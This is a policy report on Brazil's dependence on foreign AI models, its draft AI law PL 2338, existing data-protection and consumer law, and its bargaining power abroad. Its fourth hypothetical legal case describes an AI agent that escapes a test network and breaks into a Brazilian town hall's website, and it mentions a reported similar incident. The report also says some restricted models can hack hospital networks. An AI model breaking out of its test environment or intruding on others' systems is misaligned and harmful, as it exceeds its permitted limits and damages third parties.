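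These dangers justify limits on what the model may do. A model that suggests how to sort a claim, with a civil servant making the decision, can do much less damage than one that can change the payment system. For military work or software that protects a power grid, the remaining risk is a good reason to accept Ergo's longer lag or use no outside model. American models may also have hidden behaviour, and hosted ones add the risks of withdrawal and access to the data. For routine public services, a blanket ban on Chinese models would remove the strongest reserve that Washington can't switch off.

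Using Chinese models also carries a commercial risk. If the United States adopted the committee chairs' recommendation, a Brazilian company that supplies the American government might have to prove that its products contain none. This risk is greater for Embraer than for the social security institute.

If Moonshot and its rivals stopped publishing their weights, the lag would grow from three months to a year and then two years. But Brazil would have that time to respond, and the people it had trained to work with the last good model would be best able to build the next one.

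### Public infrastructure or local data and applications

Supporters of a national effort argue that Brazil can't control AI without its own computers. Luciana Santos said at the August announcement that 60% of the processing of "Brazilian intelligence" happened abroad and that the country could now do it at home. She did not explain what the percentage measures, so it is weak evidence. FACC argues more precisely that Brazilian researchers have too little capacity to train advanced models, that renting it abroad is expensive, and that foreign suppliers can limit how much is available.

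The private market is unlikely to build this capability by itself. A university laboratory can't outbid a bank for scarce chips, and open models earn their developers little, though they benefit everyone. Data centres that foreign companies build with tax breaks may add capacity, but their owners decide who can use it. Publicly owned computers also let researchers learn by running large systems, which they can't do by paying for a chatbot.

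Others counter that Brazil's advantage lies in local data, knowledge of local institutions, and applications that fit them, all of which foreign developers lack. In *Como ter soberania digital sem uma IA nacional?*, a column for the legal news site JOTA, Arcuri (2026) proposes that ontologies could give the country some autonomy without a national AI. An ontology is a formal description of the things in a field and the relations among them. An ontology for social security would define a dependant, a contribution and a pension in terms a computer can check, and link each to the relevant law.

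Such work is attractive because it outlasts any one model. If the social security institute owns the definitions, records and tests, it can use them with a different model when a better one appears or the old one disappears. Owning them would make it easier to leave a supplier, which Belli and Campos Neto both want. Cezar Taurion's view that Brazil doesn't need a rival to GPT or Claude also supports this approach.

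But even with good data, applications need a model and computers to run it on. An institute with excellent definitions and only a hosted model would still have had to find a replacement in June. An agency that can't send sensitive records abroad also needs somewhere in Brazil to process them. The view that value lies in applications is mostly about where Brazil can earn money, and it doesn't settle how to keep services running.

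The Macaíba machine would cost about 4% of the PBIA's total budget, and business innovation is due to get fourteen times as much as the machine. Brazil can therefore afford both a shared research machine and serious work on data and applications, but it should not expect the machine to bring it to the frontier. Funding for staff deserves more protection than funding for another few hundred petaflops, because the machine will stand idle without staff.

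The case for a national language model depends on which kind the government means. Officials have promised one through the partnership with Huawei and iFlytek, and FACC expects public bodies and the armed forces to use a "National LLM" on other machines as well. An existing model trained further on Brazilian law, health and public administration, with open weights and published tests, would be useful and within reach. If the government instead tries to match the best American models, it will spend years reaching the level of models that anyone can already download.

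## What Brazilian law reaches and what it misses

Brazil can regulate foreign frontier models used in the country without having one of its own. Its judges and regulators can already order a foreign company to pay damages, change how it handles data or stop offering a service. PL 2338, the proposed general law on AI, would add duties specific to AI. But Brazilian authorities have much less power to make a company keep supplying a model, or to act against a developer with no business in the country.

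### From the Senate to the Chamber

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced PL 2338 in May 2023. A temporary Senate committee examined it together with seven other AI bills and had held twelve hearings by July 2024. Eduardo Gomes, a senator from the Liberal Party, was the bill's rapporteur, the member who drafts the version for a vote. He proposed nearly all of the final text in *Complementação de Voto* on 3 December 2024.

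The committee made a few more changes and approved the bill on 5 December. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists 45 later amendments, of which their author withdrew 14 and the Senate rejected 31. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December with one change of wording and four senators recorded against it. According to Congresso em Foco, Gomes had negotiated widely and called the result neither left nor right but "of humanity".

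The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 and went to a special committee, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported three reasons: Ribeiro had not finished his report, other bills were blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. The last reason matters because any substantive change sends the bill back to the Senate, which can restore its own text.

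By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur on 25 August, when PB Agora published *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

As far as is known, the Chamber had not voted on the bill, PL 2338, by 5 December 2026, so the Senate's text is the only version that either house has approved. Congress's ordinary session ends on 22 December, which leaves little time for a vote. The bill would carry over to the next Congress, but the special committee would not, because the Chamber's temporary committees end with the four-year term. The new deputies might then have to restart the review with another rapporteur.

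### Bans and high-risk uses

PL 2338 sorts AI systems mostly by what people use them for.

| Class | Examples in the Senate text | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk | Systems meant to push people into harmful behaviour, predict crimes from personality or help produce child sexual abuse material; abusive social scoring by the state; autonomous weapons; most live biometric identification in public places | Ban |
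| High risk | Choosing job applicants or students; deciding who gets a benefit; helping doctors diagnose; helping judges apply the law; safety functions in water and electricity networks | Tests, records and an impact assessment; explanation, challenge and human review for the people affected |
| Other uses | Drafting a press release, sorting photographs | People must know they are dealing with AI; privacy and non-discrimination rules apply |

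The high-risk list has twelve entries, and regulators can add more after a public consultation and a study of the likely effects. One criterion for adding a use is serious potential harm to cybersecurity. A system that only performs a narrow preparatory task, without influencing the decision, does not count as high-risk.

The same foreign model can therefore be subject to strict rules in one office and almost none in another. If an agency uses Claude to help decide who gets a pension, that use is high-risk, but its press office's use of Claude is not. Campos Neto also judges dependence one function at a time, but by what happens when the system stops. Most of the high-risk rules instead deal with bad treatment of people that results from using a working system.

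Companies do not have to check which class their system belongs to. Gomes turned that check from a duty into a "good practice" that can earn a company more lenient treatment. CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academic and civil-society members that guides Brazil's internet policy, calls this contradictory. A company that never classifies its system may not notice that it has high-risk duties. CGI.br proposes a short compulsory check, with an even simpler version for small companies. That seems a reasonable requirement, since the rest of the law depends on getting the class right.

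The ban on autonomous weapons is also weaker than it looks, because the bill exempts systems developed and used only for national defence. Armed forces are the most likely users of such weapons, so the ban would prohibit little. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research and advocacy group, would keep the exemption but require defence systems to respect due process and basic rights, as the data protection law already does.

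The rules also affect agencies that want to keep an open-weight model as a backup. A user who substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose takes on the developer's duties. If the social security institute fine-tuned a Chinese model to sort claims, it would probably count as the developer. It would have to test and document the system, which it should do anyway, but it could not fully document training data that the Chinese company never released.

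### Duties for general-purpose models

The bill has separate rules for general-purpose systems and for generative systems, which produce text, images, sound, video or code. Their developers must document how they built a system and assess its risks, whereas the general check is optional.

If the assessment finds "systemic risk", the developer has further duties before releasing the system commercially:

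- describe the model, and document its tests for reasonably foreseeable risks
- document the risks that remain
- use only lawfully collected data, and respect the bill's copyright rules
- publish a summary of the training data
- design the system to use less energy and produce less waste
- write instructions that other companies in the supply chain can understand

The duties cover both hosted and open-weight models, including those under free licences. A developer that sells access over the internet must also help its customers reduce risks and respect people's rights. This duty lasts only while the developer provides the service, so it owes no such help to a customer it has cut off.

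Systemic risk means possible harm from a general-purpose or generative system with a significant impact on fundamental rights. The definition has no numerical threshold, whereas the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. A numerical threshold is easier to apply but goes out of date as training methods improve. The Brazilian definition will last longer, but developers will be unsure whether they are covered until ANPD issues detailed rules.

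It also fits the events of 2026 poorly. It does not mention hacking, weapons or loss of human control. A regulator could argue that a model able to hack into hospitals' computers threatens the rights to health and privacy, but the developer could dispute that. The duties are mostly documentation. The text does not require outside experts to test a model, the developer to protect the weights from theft, or anyone to warn customers before withdrawing the model.

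### Regulators, penalties and companies abroad

The bill would create a national system for AI regulation (SIA), coordinated by ANPD. Existing regulators would keep their own sectors, so the Central Bank would write the detailed rules for AI in banking. ANPD would regulate activities that no existing regulator covers, probably including the development of general-purpose models. It could also audit high-risk systems. CADE, the competition authority, could demand training data for high-risk systems when it has concrete signs of an antitrust violation.

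ANPD's role under PL 2338 is open to constitutional challenge because only the president can propose laws that create or restructure executive bodies, and the bill came from a senator. A company facing a fine could make that argument in court. A separate bill, PL 6237/2025, also covers the governance system, and passing both would make a challenge harder.

Penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban on supplying a system. ANPD could also impose urgent measures, including daily fines, before finishing a case. Ordinary fines are limited to R$50 million per infraction "or", for private companies, up to 2% of the group's gross revenue in Brazil, but the wording does not make clear which limit prevails. The 2% limit is lower for groups with Brazilian revenue below R$2.5 billion. With revenue of R$500 million, for example, it would be R$10 million.

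The bill would also leave a gap between duties and penalties. Its rules for general-purpose models would apply 180 days after publication, but its penalties only after 730. If the official gazette published the law on 1 March 2027, developers would have duties from late August 2027 but face no fines under it until the end of February 2029. Other laws would still apply during those 550 days, but ANPD could not use the new penalties to make a foreign developer publish its data summary.

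The Senate text has no clause on when it applies to developers abroad and does not require them to appoint a representative in Brazil. It concerns AI "in Brazil" and treats anyone who puts a system on the market under their own name as a developer, even if the system is free. A court would probably apply the text to an American company selling subscriptions to Brazilians. The result is much less certain for a company that sells a model only to a Portuguese firm, which then uses it to serve customers in Recife.

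The harshest penalty would also worsen the dependence problem. If ANPD suspended a foreign model that hospitals relied on, the hospitals would lose it, as they would if the US government ordered access cut off. But a Brazilian regulator can hear from the hospitals first and give them time to switch.

### Copyright, costs and lobbying

Copyright was one of the hardest parts to negotiate. Under the Senate text, commercial developers would have to publish a summary of the protected works they used and pay the rights holders, who could negotiate alone or collectively. Rights holders could also forbid the use of their works. Universities, museums, libraries and similar bodies could analyse works for non-commercial research without paying, unless an AI company controlled or had a stake in the institution.

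Pro-Música Brasil (2024), which represents record companies, had asked senators for stricter rules under which developers would need permission to use any protected work, would have to pay for it, and would have no copyright in what AI systems generate. A group of artists led by the producer Paula Lavigne also met Pacheco and the government's leader in Congress. They argue that a songwriter's work has commercial value as training data and that a system trained on it can compete with the songwriter.

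The argument against requiring permission or payment is that dealing with millions of rights holders is slow and expensive, especially for a small company. Senator Marcos Rogério proposed removing copyright from the bill, arguing that it was too complex for a general AI law. But CGI.br argues that the law needs at least basic copyright rules, even if Congress adds detail later.

A law that bound only companies training models in Brazil would put a Brazilian developer such as Maritaca at a disadvantage, since its American competitors train elsewhere. The bill partly avoids this by requiring foreign developers of systemic-risk models to respect its copyright rules before selling in Brazil, wherever they trained the models. The rules might not cover smaller foreign models. Copyright payments would go only to rights holders living in Brazil or in countries that give Brazilians equivalent protection,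 so many American publishers would probably get nothing.

Industry groups also objected to the general cost of compliance. CGI.br replies that most systems would have few new duties, because privacy and non-discrimination are already legal requirements, and that regulators could simplify the rules for small companies and researchers. This answers the fear that every start-up would need a compliance department, but it is less convincing for a start-up that sells software to choose job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Gomes does not estimate what the duties would cost such a company, so its owners cannot tell whether they could afford to comply with simplified rules.

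Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, blamed lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry, and resistance from the right, for an earlier failure to hold the committee vote. The outcome of the senators' last proposals gives this account some support.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Take internet applications off the high-risk list | Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas | Accepted |
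| Require a specific law to regulate online speech | Marcos Rogério | Rejected on 3 December, accepted on 5 December |
| Limit the duties for general-purpose and generative AI to high-risk systems | Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas, Laércio Oliveira | Rejected |
| Remove the copyright rules | Marcos Rogério | Rules kept, with adjustments |
| Guarantee human review when AI is used to dismiss or punish workers | Humberto Costa, Rogério Carvalho | Rejected |
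| Create duty-free zones for AI data centres | Carlos Viana | Rejected, to protect Brazilian equipment makers |

Opponents of strict rules won the changes that mattered most to social media companies but lost on general-purpose models and copyright. Lobbying is a plausible reason for the first result, but not the only one, because Gomes also considered the clause on internet applications too vague and a danger to free expression.

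Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes then removed two references to "information integrity" at the opposition's request. One was a criterion for naming new high-risk uses. The other was an article requiring developers of generative AI to reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and access to information before release. The second removal is the greater loss for users of foreign chatbots, because the article applied to every generative system sold commercially, with or without systemic risk.

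Rogério (2024) defended the separate treatment of online speech by citing an international treaty on civil rights, under which only a law, not a regulator's rule, can restrict expression. CGI.br wants to delete the resulting article because it prevents regulators from acting on systems that remove or recommend posts. Rogério's argument is strong where a regulator would decide what people may post, but weaker against a rule that only makes a company test whether its moderation software works equally well in Portuguese.

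Ribeiro ruled out adding the disputed tax incentives for data centres to the Chamber's version, as Sobreira reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (2026). Congress dealt with those incentives in the Redata law.

### What existing law already allows

Some rules still cover AI despite the postponement, so Startupi went too far in describing it as leaving companies in a legal vacuum. The same article mentions strict rules from the electoral court on AI in the 2026 campaign. Three general laws also apply to AI systems, including many that companies run from abroad.

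| Law | When it applies to a foreign company | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| General data protection law, 2018 | It processes data in Brazil, offers goods or services to people there, or uses personal data collected there | Orders to stop processing; fines of up to 2% of Brazilian revenue, with a ceiling of R$50 million per infraction |
| Marco Civil, the internet law of 2014 | It collects data in Brazil and either serves the Brazilian public or has a group company there | Fines of up to 10% of the group's Brazilian revenue; suspension of the activities involved |
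| Consumer Defence Code, 1990 | It supplies consumers in Brazil | Damages without proof of fault; a lawsuit in the consumer's home court; administrative penalties |

The data protection law also lets people request a review of fully automated decisions. It does not guarantee that a person will do the review, but PL 2338 would add that guarantee for high-risk systems.

ANPD has already used its powers against a foreign AI developer. In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train generative AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. On 2 July ANPD ordered it to stop using Brazilians' data for this or face a daily fine of R$50,000. Meta complied and switched off some generative AI features in Brazil. On 30 August ANPD let the training resume after Meta agreed to notify users, give them a simple way to object, and exclude minors' data.

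The case shows that a Brazilian regulator can, within weeks, change how a foreign company trains its models. Meta was easy to pressure because it had offices, advertisers and well over 100 million users in Brazil. A developer with none of these could ignore a daily fine. Enforcement also has a drawback, since a company can respond to a demand by offering Brazilians less, as Meta did when it withdrew features.

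When a foreign company refuses to comply, Brazilian courts can block its service, as they did with the social network X. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office, disobeyed court orders to block accounts and did not name a legal representative. Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered internet providers to block the service on 30 August. X returned on 8 October, after appointing a representative and paying about R$28.6 million in fines. A judge could have a foreign chatbot blocked in the same way. But blocking puts pressure on a company only if it wants access to Brazilian users, and it would not stop anyone from running an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

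### Four related bills

Congress is also considering narrower bills. PL 4752/2025, by Senator Esperidião Amin, would create the general cybersecurity law that Brazil still lacks and a national programme for digital security and resilience. The bill matters for restricted models such as Mythos because it concerns defenders, whom Brazilian law can reach even when the attacker and the model's developer are abroad. It is not known to have passed.

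In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers. It covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, data deletion and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Much of the bill overlaps with PL 2338. If Congress passed both without reconciling them, a company might have to follow two procedures for the same complaint.

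The same committee approved PL 6706/25, which would amend the Marco Civil to apply data protection rules to data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. ANPD based its order against Meta on existing law, so for personal data the bill would mostly confirm a power ANPD has already used.

The government's digital markets bill, PL 4675/2025, would let CADE set special obligations for very large platforms. CADE could designate groups with annual revenue above R$5 billion in Brazil or R$50 billion worldwide. Google would easily meet the revenue threshold. CADE could, for instance, require a designated company to let customers move their data to a competitor, which would make it easier to switch suppliers.

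### A foreign chatbot harms a user in Brazil

Four hypothetical cases show the reach and limits of these laws. No Brazilian court is known to have decided a case exactly like any of these, so the legal conclusions are inferences from the texts of the laws.

Suppose a man in Recife pays for an American chatbot, asks how much of a medicine he can safely take, and ends up in hospital because the answer was wrong. Under the Consumer Defence Code, he has to show that the service was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. The company can avoid liability by proving that the service had no defect or that he alone was to blame, for example because he ignored a clear warning. A judge can also make the company prove facts that the man has no means of proving himself.

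A claimant can sue an American developer in Recife. Collecting damages is easy if the developer has a subsidiary or bank account in Brazil. If it doesn't, the claimant may have to ask an American court to recognise the Brazilian judgment, which could cost more than the damages.

PL 2338 would leave the consumer rules in place. It would require the judge to shift the burden of proof when the way an AI system works makes proof excessively difficult, whereas the consumer code gives the judge more discretion. The man's lawyer could also ask for the developer's test records. These changes would usefully strengthen a right he already has.

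### A public service loses a foreign model

Suppose the social security institute uses a hosted American model to sort benefit claims, and the US government orders the developer to cut off foreign users, delaying thousands of payments.

The claimants have a good case against the institute. Idec (2024), a consumer organisation, points out that the Constitution makes public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, liable for damage without proof of fault. The claimants would still have to show that the delay harmed them. A judge could order the institute to pay by a set date, and the institute would then have to find people to do the work.

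The institute's case against the developer is much weaker. Brazil's procurement law allows penalties when a supplier fails to deliver, but the developer would argue that its government made delivery illegal. The Civil Code normally excuses a failure caused by an unavoidable event, unless the supplier expressly accepted that risk. Who pays could therefore depend on the contract's wording. A Brazilian court order would be unlikely to restore access to the model, because the developer would risk prosecution in the United States if it complied.

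The 2024 text of PL 2338 addresses this case directly. Under it, governments should seek to avoid technological dependence and favour the continuity of the systems they buy, but this is a guideline with no test or penalty. A firmer rule requires access to data and full portability when a public body uses high-risk AI, which includes systems that decide on benefits. The institute could move its records to another system quickly, but the rule does not give it the model's weights or a replacement.

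### An attacker uses a model that nobody offers in Brazil

In the next case, criminals abroad steal an account for a restricted model and use it to break into a state hospital's network. The developer has never offered the model in Brazil.

Breaking into a computer to obtain or destroy data is a crime under the Brazilian Penal Code, and Brazilian law applies when the damage occurs in Brazil. Police can ask the American authorities to preserve and hand over the developer's records under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which Brazil joined in 2023 and the United States is also party to. China and Russia are not parties, so a Chinese developer's records or a gang based in Russia would be harder to reach. If the intruders took patients' data and this could cause the patients significant harm, the hospital must notify them and ANPD.

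Legal action against the developer would be difficult. The developer did not serve the Brazilian public or sell anything to the hospital, so the internet and consumer laws are hard to apply. The hospital could claim damages for negligence under the Civil Code, but it would have to show that weak account security made the attack possible.

PL 2338 would change almost nothing in this case. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a model is released commercially, and this developer released nothing in Brazil. The bill would require developers to take measures against the uses it bans, but hacking is not one of them.

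### A developer's agent enters a Brazilian website

In the last case, an American developer is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, in what is meant to be a closed network. A mistake leaves the agent connected to the internet, and it breaks into the website of a town hall in Minas Gerais. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face in July.

The crime of breaking into a computer requires intent. The agent is not a legal person, and the employees did not mean to attack anyone, so a prosecution would probably fail. A civil claim has better prospects because the Civil Code requires compensation without proof of fault when someone's regular activity is inherently risky to others. The town hall could argue that testing agents that can hack is such an activity. If the agent copied residents' personal data from a server in Brazil, ANPD could also open a case.

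PL 2338 exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing "in real conditions". The town hall would argue that breaking into a real website counts as real conditions, and the developer would reply that it had planned a closed test. If the town hall won, the developer would have to keep its system safe and report serious incidents. But the reporting duty applies only after regulators have set a deadline and criteria. The bill is also unclear on whether it covers a company whose only contact with Brazil was an accident.

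| Case | Current law | What PL 2338 would add | What neither provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot harms a user | Damages without proof of fault; suit at home | Easier proof; test records | A simple way to collect from a company without assets in Brazil |
| Public service loses a model | State liable to claimants; weak claim against the supplier | Data portability; a guideline on dependence | Continued access or a working replacement |
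| Attack with a model not offered in Brazil | Criminal case against the attackers; international requests for evidence | Almost nothing | Duties for the developer; protection from the attack itself |
| Agent enters a website during a test | Probably no crime; good argument for civil damages | Possible safety and reporting duties | A clear duty to tell the victim promptly |

### Gaps that a new statute could close

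The uncertainty about companies abroad is the easiest gap to fix. The Chamber could add a clause, modelled on the data protection law, that covers any developer offering a system to people in Brazil. It could also require large developers to keep a representative authorized to receive court orders and provide records. A threshold based on revenue or users would be better than a requirement for every developer, which would lead some small foreign developers to avoid Brazil. Stricter duties for American companies could bring trade pressure from the US government.

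A statute could also cover the runaway test by requiring a developer whose system enters a Brazilian computer without permission to tell the owner and the authorities within a fixed time, whatever the test's purpose. Otherwise, the owner may not know about the intrusion. Enforcement would be weak against a company with no assets in Brazil, because American courts do not normally collect another government's fines. But most frontier developers want Brazilian customers, which gives them a reason to comply.

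Congress could turn the guideline on dependence into a requirement for public services. Before using a hosted model for an essential function, an agency would have to show that it could keep performing that function without the model, and repeat the test every year. This would do more for continuity of service than fining the supplier. The federal government can already impose this rule on its own ministries by decree, so it needs Congress mainly to extend the rule to states, municipalities and private hospitals.

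Contracts can settle matters that a general law handles badly. An agency could require its supplier to give notice before changing or withdrawing a model, help with the move to another one, and pay a refund if a foreign order stops the service. It could also make the supplier bear the financial risk of such an order, though the supplier would charge for that. The agency would still need a tested replacement and people able to run it.

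Brazil can get the remaining help, such as faster access to evidence or a warning before an export order takes effect, only if other governments agree to it. Even a good treaty would be of limited use against hackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers, because they have no account with the developer that police could trace or close. A hospital's best protection against them is still to install security updates quickly.

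## Brazil's bargaining power and voice abroad

Brazilian law can't make the US government give a warning before it cuts off a model, or make Anthropic admit a Brazilian agency to its security programme. Brazil can get such commitments only by agreement. Its diplomats can seek a voice in making international rules for AI by attending meetings, drafting texts and winning votes. They can also seek access to the systems themselves, but that requires a company willing to supply Brazil and a government willing to allow it, and a good record at the United Nations doesn't oblige either to agree.

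### Lula's campaign for international rules

President Lula has spoken about AI at every UN General Assembly since 2024. That year he said that inequalities in AI amounted to an oligopoly of knowledge, and he counted the power to make and enforce laws online as part of sovereignty (Lula da Silva, 2024). In 2025, according to a transcript by Rev, he committed Brazil to building multilateral AI governance in line with the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology that UN members had adopted a year earlier.

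Brazil has pursued the same aim in smaller groups. BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China, Russia, India and South Africa, approved decisions on AI governance at its Rio summit in July 2025 (Lula da Silva, *Discurso do presidente Lula na Cúpula Virtual do BRICS*, 2025). At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Lula warned that AI could concentrate power in a few countries and corporations (Asianet Newsable, *Lula calls for global AI governance to prevent deepening inequalities*, 2026). He wanted the UN to be the main forum for AI rules and described the concentration of computing and data in a few conglomerates as domination rather than innovation (New Kerala, *Lula Calls for UN-Led AI Governance to Prevent Tech Domination*).

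On 22 September 2026 Lula opened the UN General Assembly's debate for the tenth time. He said that Brazil needed "partners with a positive agenda that promotes development", in the translation published as *President Lula's full speech at the 81st UN General Assembly* (Lula da Silva and Fox, 2026). He also opposed dividing the world into spheres of influence, according to Xinhua's *Lula advierte de crisis de credibilidad de ONU y pide multilateralismo* (2026). Folha reported that he asked for rules on AI and complained that "techno-oligarchs" were disregarding the international scientific panel on the subject. As the newspaper presented it, he objected that governments had no part in the discussion of AI's future, which is a different grievance from having no access to Mythos.

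The scientific panel is one of the few institutions to come out of this diplomacy. The General Assembly created it in 2025 to assess the evidence on AI, but governments and companies can ignore its findings. Many countries wanted the panel, so it is hard to tell how much Brazil contributed. No UN or BRICS text requires a developer to supply a country, or requires a government to give notice before cutting one off. Such an agreement would need to include the United States, where most frontier developers are based. According to *Lula x Trump* (Pizarro, 2026), President Trump also addressed the Assembly that day and set out a different view of AI regulation.

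The developers had their own proposals at the UN. Folha reported that OpenAI wanted the US government to lead technical cooperation on AI and warned that the system could otherwise be fragmented, unequal and full of conflict. Dario Amodei of Anthropic repeated his call for the leading companies, most of them American or Chinese, to cooperate and slow down.

Brazil would have a vote under Lula's proposal, but it would have to persuade the US government under OpenAI's. The main parties under Amodei's proposal would be companies, none of them Brazilian. His proposal could still help Brazil, because slower releases would give defenders more time to repair their software. OpenAI's proposal might produce common standards sooner than the UN could, but the US government would lead the arrangement and keep the power it used in June 2026.

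Governments might find it easier to agree on a narrow rule than on general AI governance. They could promise to give notice before cutting off a model that another country's public services use. Britain and Japan lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June, as Brazil did, so they would have reason to support such a rule. Brazil is not known to have proposed one.

### Celso Amorim on the two poles

Celso Amorim, Lula's chief foreign policy adviser, told a security conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 2026 that neither Latin America nor Europe was leading in AI. According to The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race*, he said there were "two poles, the United States and China", and that Brazil should side with neither and draw capital and technology from both. He saw BRICS as part of the Global South's response, and Europe as a natural ally on regulation and AI ethics.

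Amorim distinguished multipolarity, in which several countries or blocs hold power, from multilateralism, in which states act through common rules and institutions. Several powers could divide the world into spheres of influence if they have no common rules, and common institutions could become tools of the strongest state if power is not spread among several countries or blocs.

Brazil depends on multilateralism for a voice in AI rules, but its access to AI models has so far depended more on the United States and China both having developers near the frontier. A ministry that loses an American model can download a Chinese one. BRICS expands Brazil's options less than its size suggests, because China is the only member with developers near the frontier.

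### When a resource gives Brazil leverage

Brazil has resources that American companies and officials want, but it can trade them for AI access only if three conditions hold. The buyer must lack an equally good source elsewhere, Brazil must be able to withhold the resource without hurting itself more than the buyer, and the buyer must be able to grant the access or influence whoever can.

Brazil can win concessions from a foreign company only up to the value the company gains by choosing Brazil over its best alternative. Suppose an American company would save $50 million (an invented figure) by building a data centre in Brazil instead of Chile. Brazil can ask for concessions worth up to $50 million, even if the data centre costs $2 billion, because beyond that the company would do better in Chile.

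American officials value Brazilian customers. When the Office of the US Trade Representative imposed new tariffs in July 2026, its head, Jamieson Greer, complained that American producers could not properly reach an "important market with over 210 million consumers" (USTR 2026). A large market helps Brazil regulate companies that want to stay in it, as ANPD did with Meta, but it is much less useful for obtaining a restricted model. The government would have to threaten, for example, to block Claude unless Anthropic gave GSI access to Mythos, and the Brazilian companies that use Claude would suffer first. No Brazilian law clearly allows blocking for that purpose. Anthropic also restricts Mythos for security reasons, which would still apply if it gained a few million more subscribers.

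Frontier developers need electricity more directly than anything else Brazil can offer. Brookings' *An unexpected opening for US-Brazil tech cooperation* (2025) notes that about 90% of Brazil's electricity comes from renewable sources and that the country has the infrastructure to transmit it. In the United States, energy supply is a central difficulty for Stargate, a private project to build data centres with a capacity of nearly 10 gigawatts. But developers can also build elsewhere, including at a planned 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi. Brazil is still a small part of the world data centre market, so if it refused to supply a developer, the developer would lose some money and time but could continue its work.

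Brazil gains bargaining power over a company once it has built a data centre there, because the company can no longer take the project to another country. Economists call this an "obsolescing bargain", because the terms the investor won at the start become harder to defend. The Brookings commentary cites $1.8 billion that Amazon Web Services committed to Brazil in 2024 and $2.7 billion from Microsoft. Brazil could later require such companies to reserve more computing for local users, though future investors would then ask for protection. The companies would also be giving up only computing capacity, not model weights, which in many cases belong to someone else. ByteDance's project at Pecém, for example, gives Brazil no leverage over Anthropic or OpenAI.

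The government has already offered much of what it could have traded. Brookings describes the Redata tax break as partly a response to Trump's tariffs. Companies that claim the tax break don't have to give Brazil access to models in return. The executive could still use the detailed rules to make the capacity reserved for Brazil more useful to universities and start-ups. It probably can't require companies to supply models, because Congress did not include that duty in the law.

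Public purchasing is the source of leverage that Brazil's executive controls most directly. Brazil has spent roughly R$2 billion a year on foreign licences, but this money is split among several suppliers and is unlikely to affect whom Anthropic admits to its top tier. A ministry that can't move its records also can't credibly threaten to leave its supplier. Suppliers do compete for this money, however, so a joint federal contract could require notice before a model is withdrawn. It could also require help with security, since Google and Microsoft both sell to the Brazilian state and were launch partners in Project Glasswing.

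Britain can also offer developers skilled testing. Its AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates frontier models, had access to Glasswing, Folha reported. The institute found that Anthropic's models could overcome weak defences on their own, a useful result for both the company and the public. Britain is also a close American ally, so its testing skill may not be why it got access. Still, a Brazilian team able to test models in Portuguese or on payment systems like Pix would give developers a reason to cooperate without being threatened.

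### Rare earths and what they could buy

Critical minerals come closest to meeting all the conditions. Brazil has the world's second-largest reserves of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, batteries and weapons. China has the largest and controls about 91% of refining, according to The Star. In June, Christopher Garman of the consultancy Eurasia Group told a seminar in Brasília that the United States wanted to move at "warp speed" (Argus Media, *US 'shovel ready' on Brazil rare earths*, 2026). The White House had identified Brazil and Malaysia as possible partners.

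Brazil has been slow to accept an American proposal for a federal agreement on critical minerals. In March American officials were still waiting for an answer, and they signed a preliminary agreement with the state of Goiás, according to Reuters' *US in talks with Brazil on critical minerals, signs Goias deal* (2026). Creamer Media's *US hosts critical minerals event in Brazil amid diplomatic strains* reported that, the week before, Brazilian federal officials had pulled out of an American minerals forum. In May Lula told Trump that the deposits were open to American, Chinese or other investors who would refine the minerals in Brazil. Amorim went further in an interview that NeoFeed summarised, saying that Brazil should first define its own needs, including those of AI and defence, and export only the surplus.

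These terms concern industry, and Brazil is not known to have asked for access to AI models in return. Anthropic and OpenAI would struggle to offer that access in such a deal, since they do not run mines or make magnets. The US government could instead promise Brazil notice of any export order, or exempt named Brazilian public services from one. It could also support a Brazilian application to the top tier of Anthropic's security programme, which it helps to review.

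Such a promise would be hard to enforce. The June order took effect within hours, and a later administration could withdraw an exemption just as quickly. Brazil could discourage withdrawal by tying mineral shipments to access, so that shipments would slow if access stopped. It would need legal control over exports to do this, and it has barely begun to establish that control.

Lula signed a national policy on critical minerals into law on 16 September 2026, and a council will have a central part in applying it. The law guarantees business two seats on the council but reserves none for affected communities or civil society, according to Dallabrida Wisentainer (2026) in *Minerais Críticos*. In *Terras raras*, Edna Aparecida da Silva (2026) called the law too small a step because it establishes formal sovereignty over the minerals without the instruments to make it effective. Campos Neto described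 the same gap between legal authority and practical control in digital systems.

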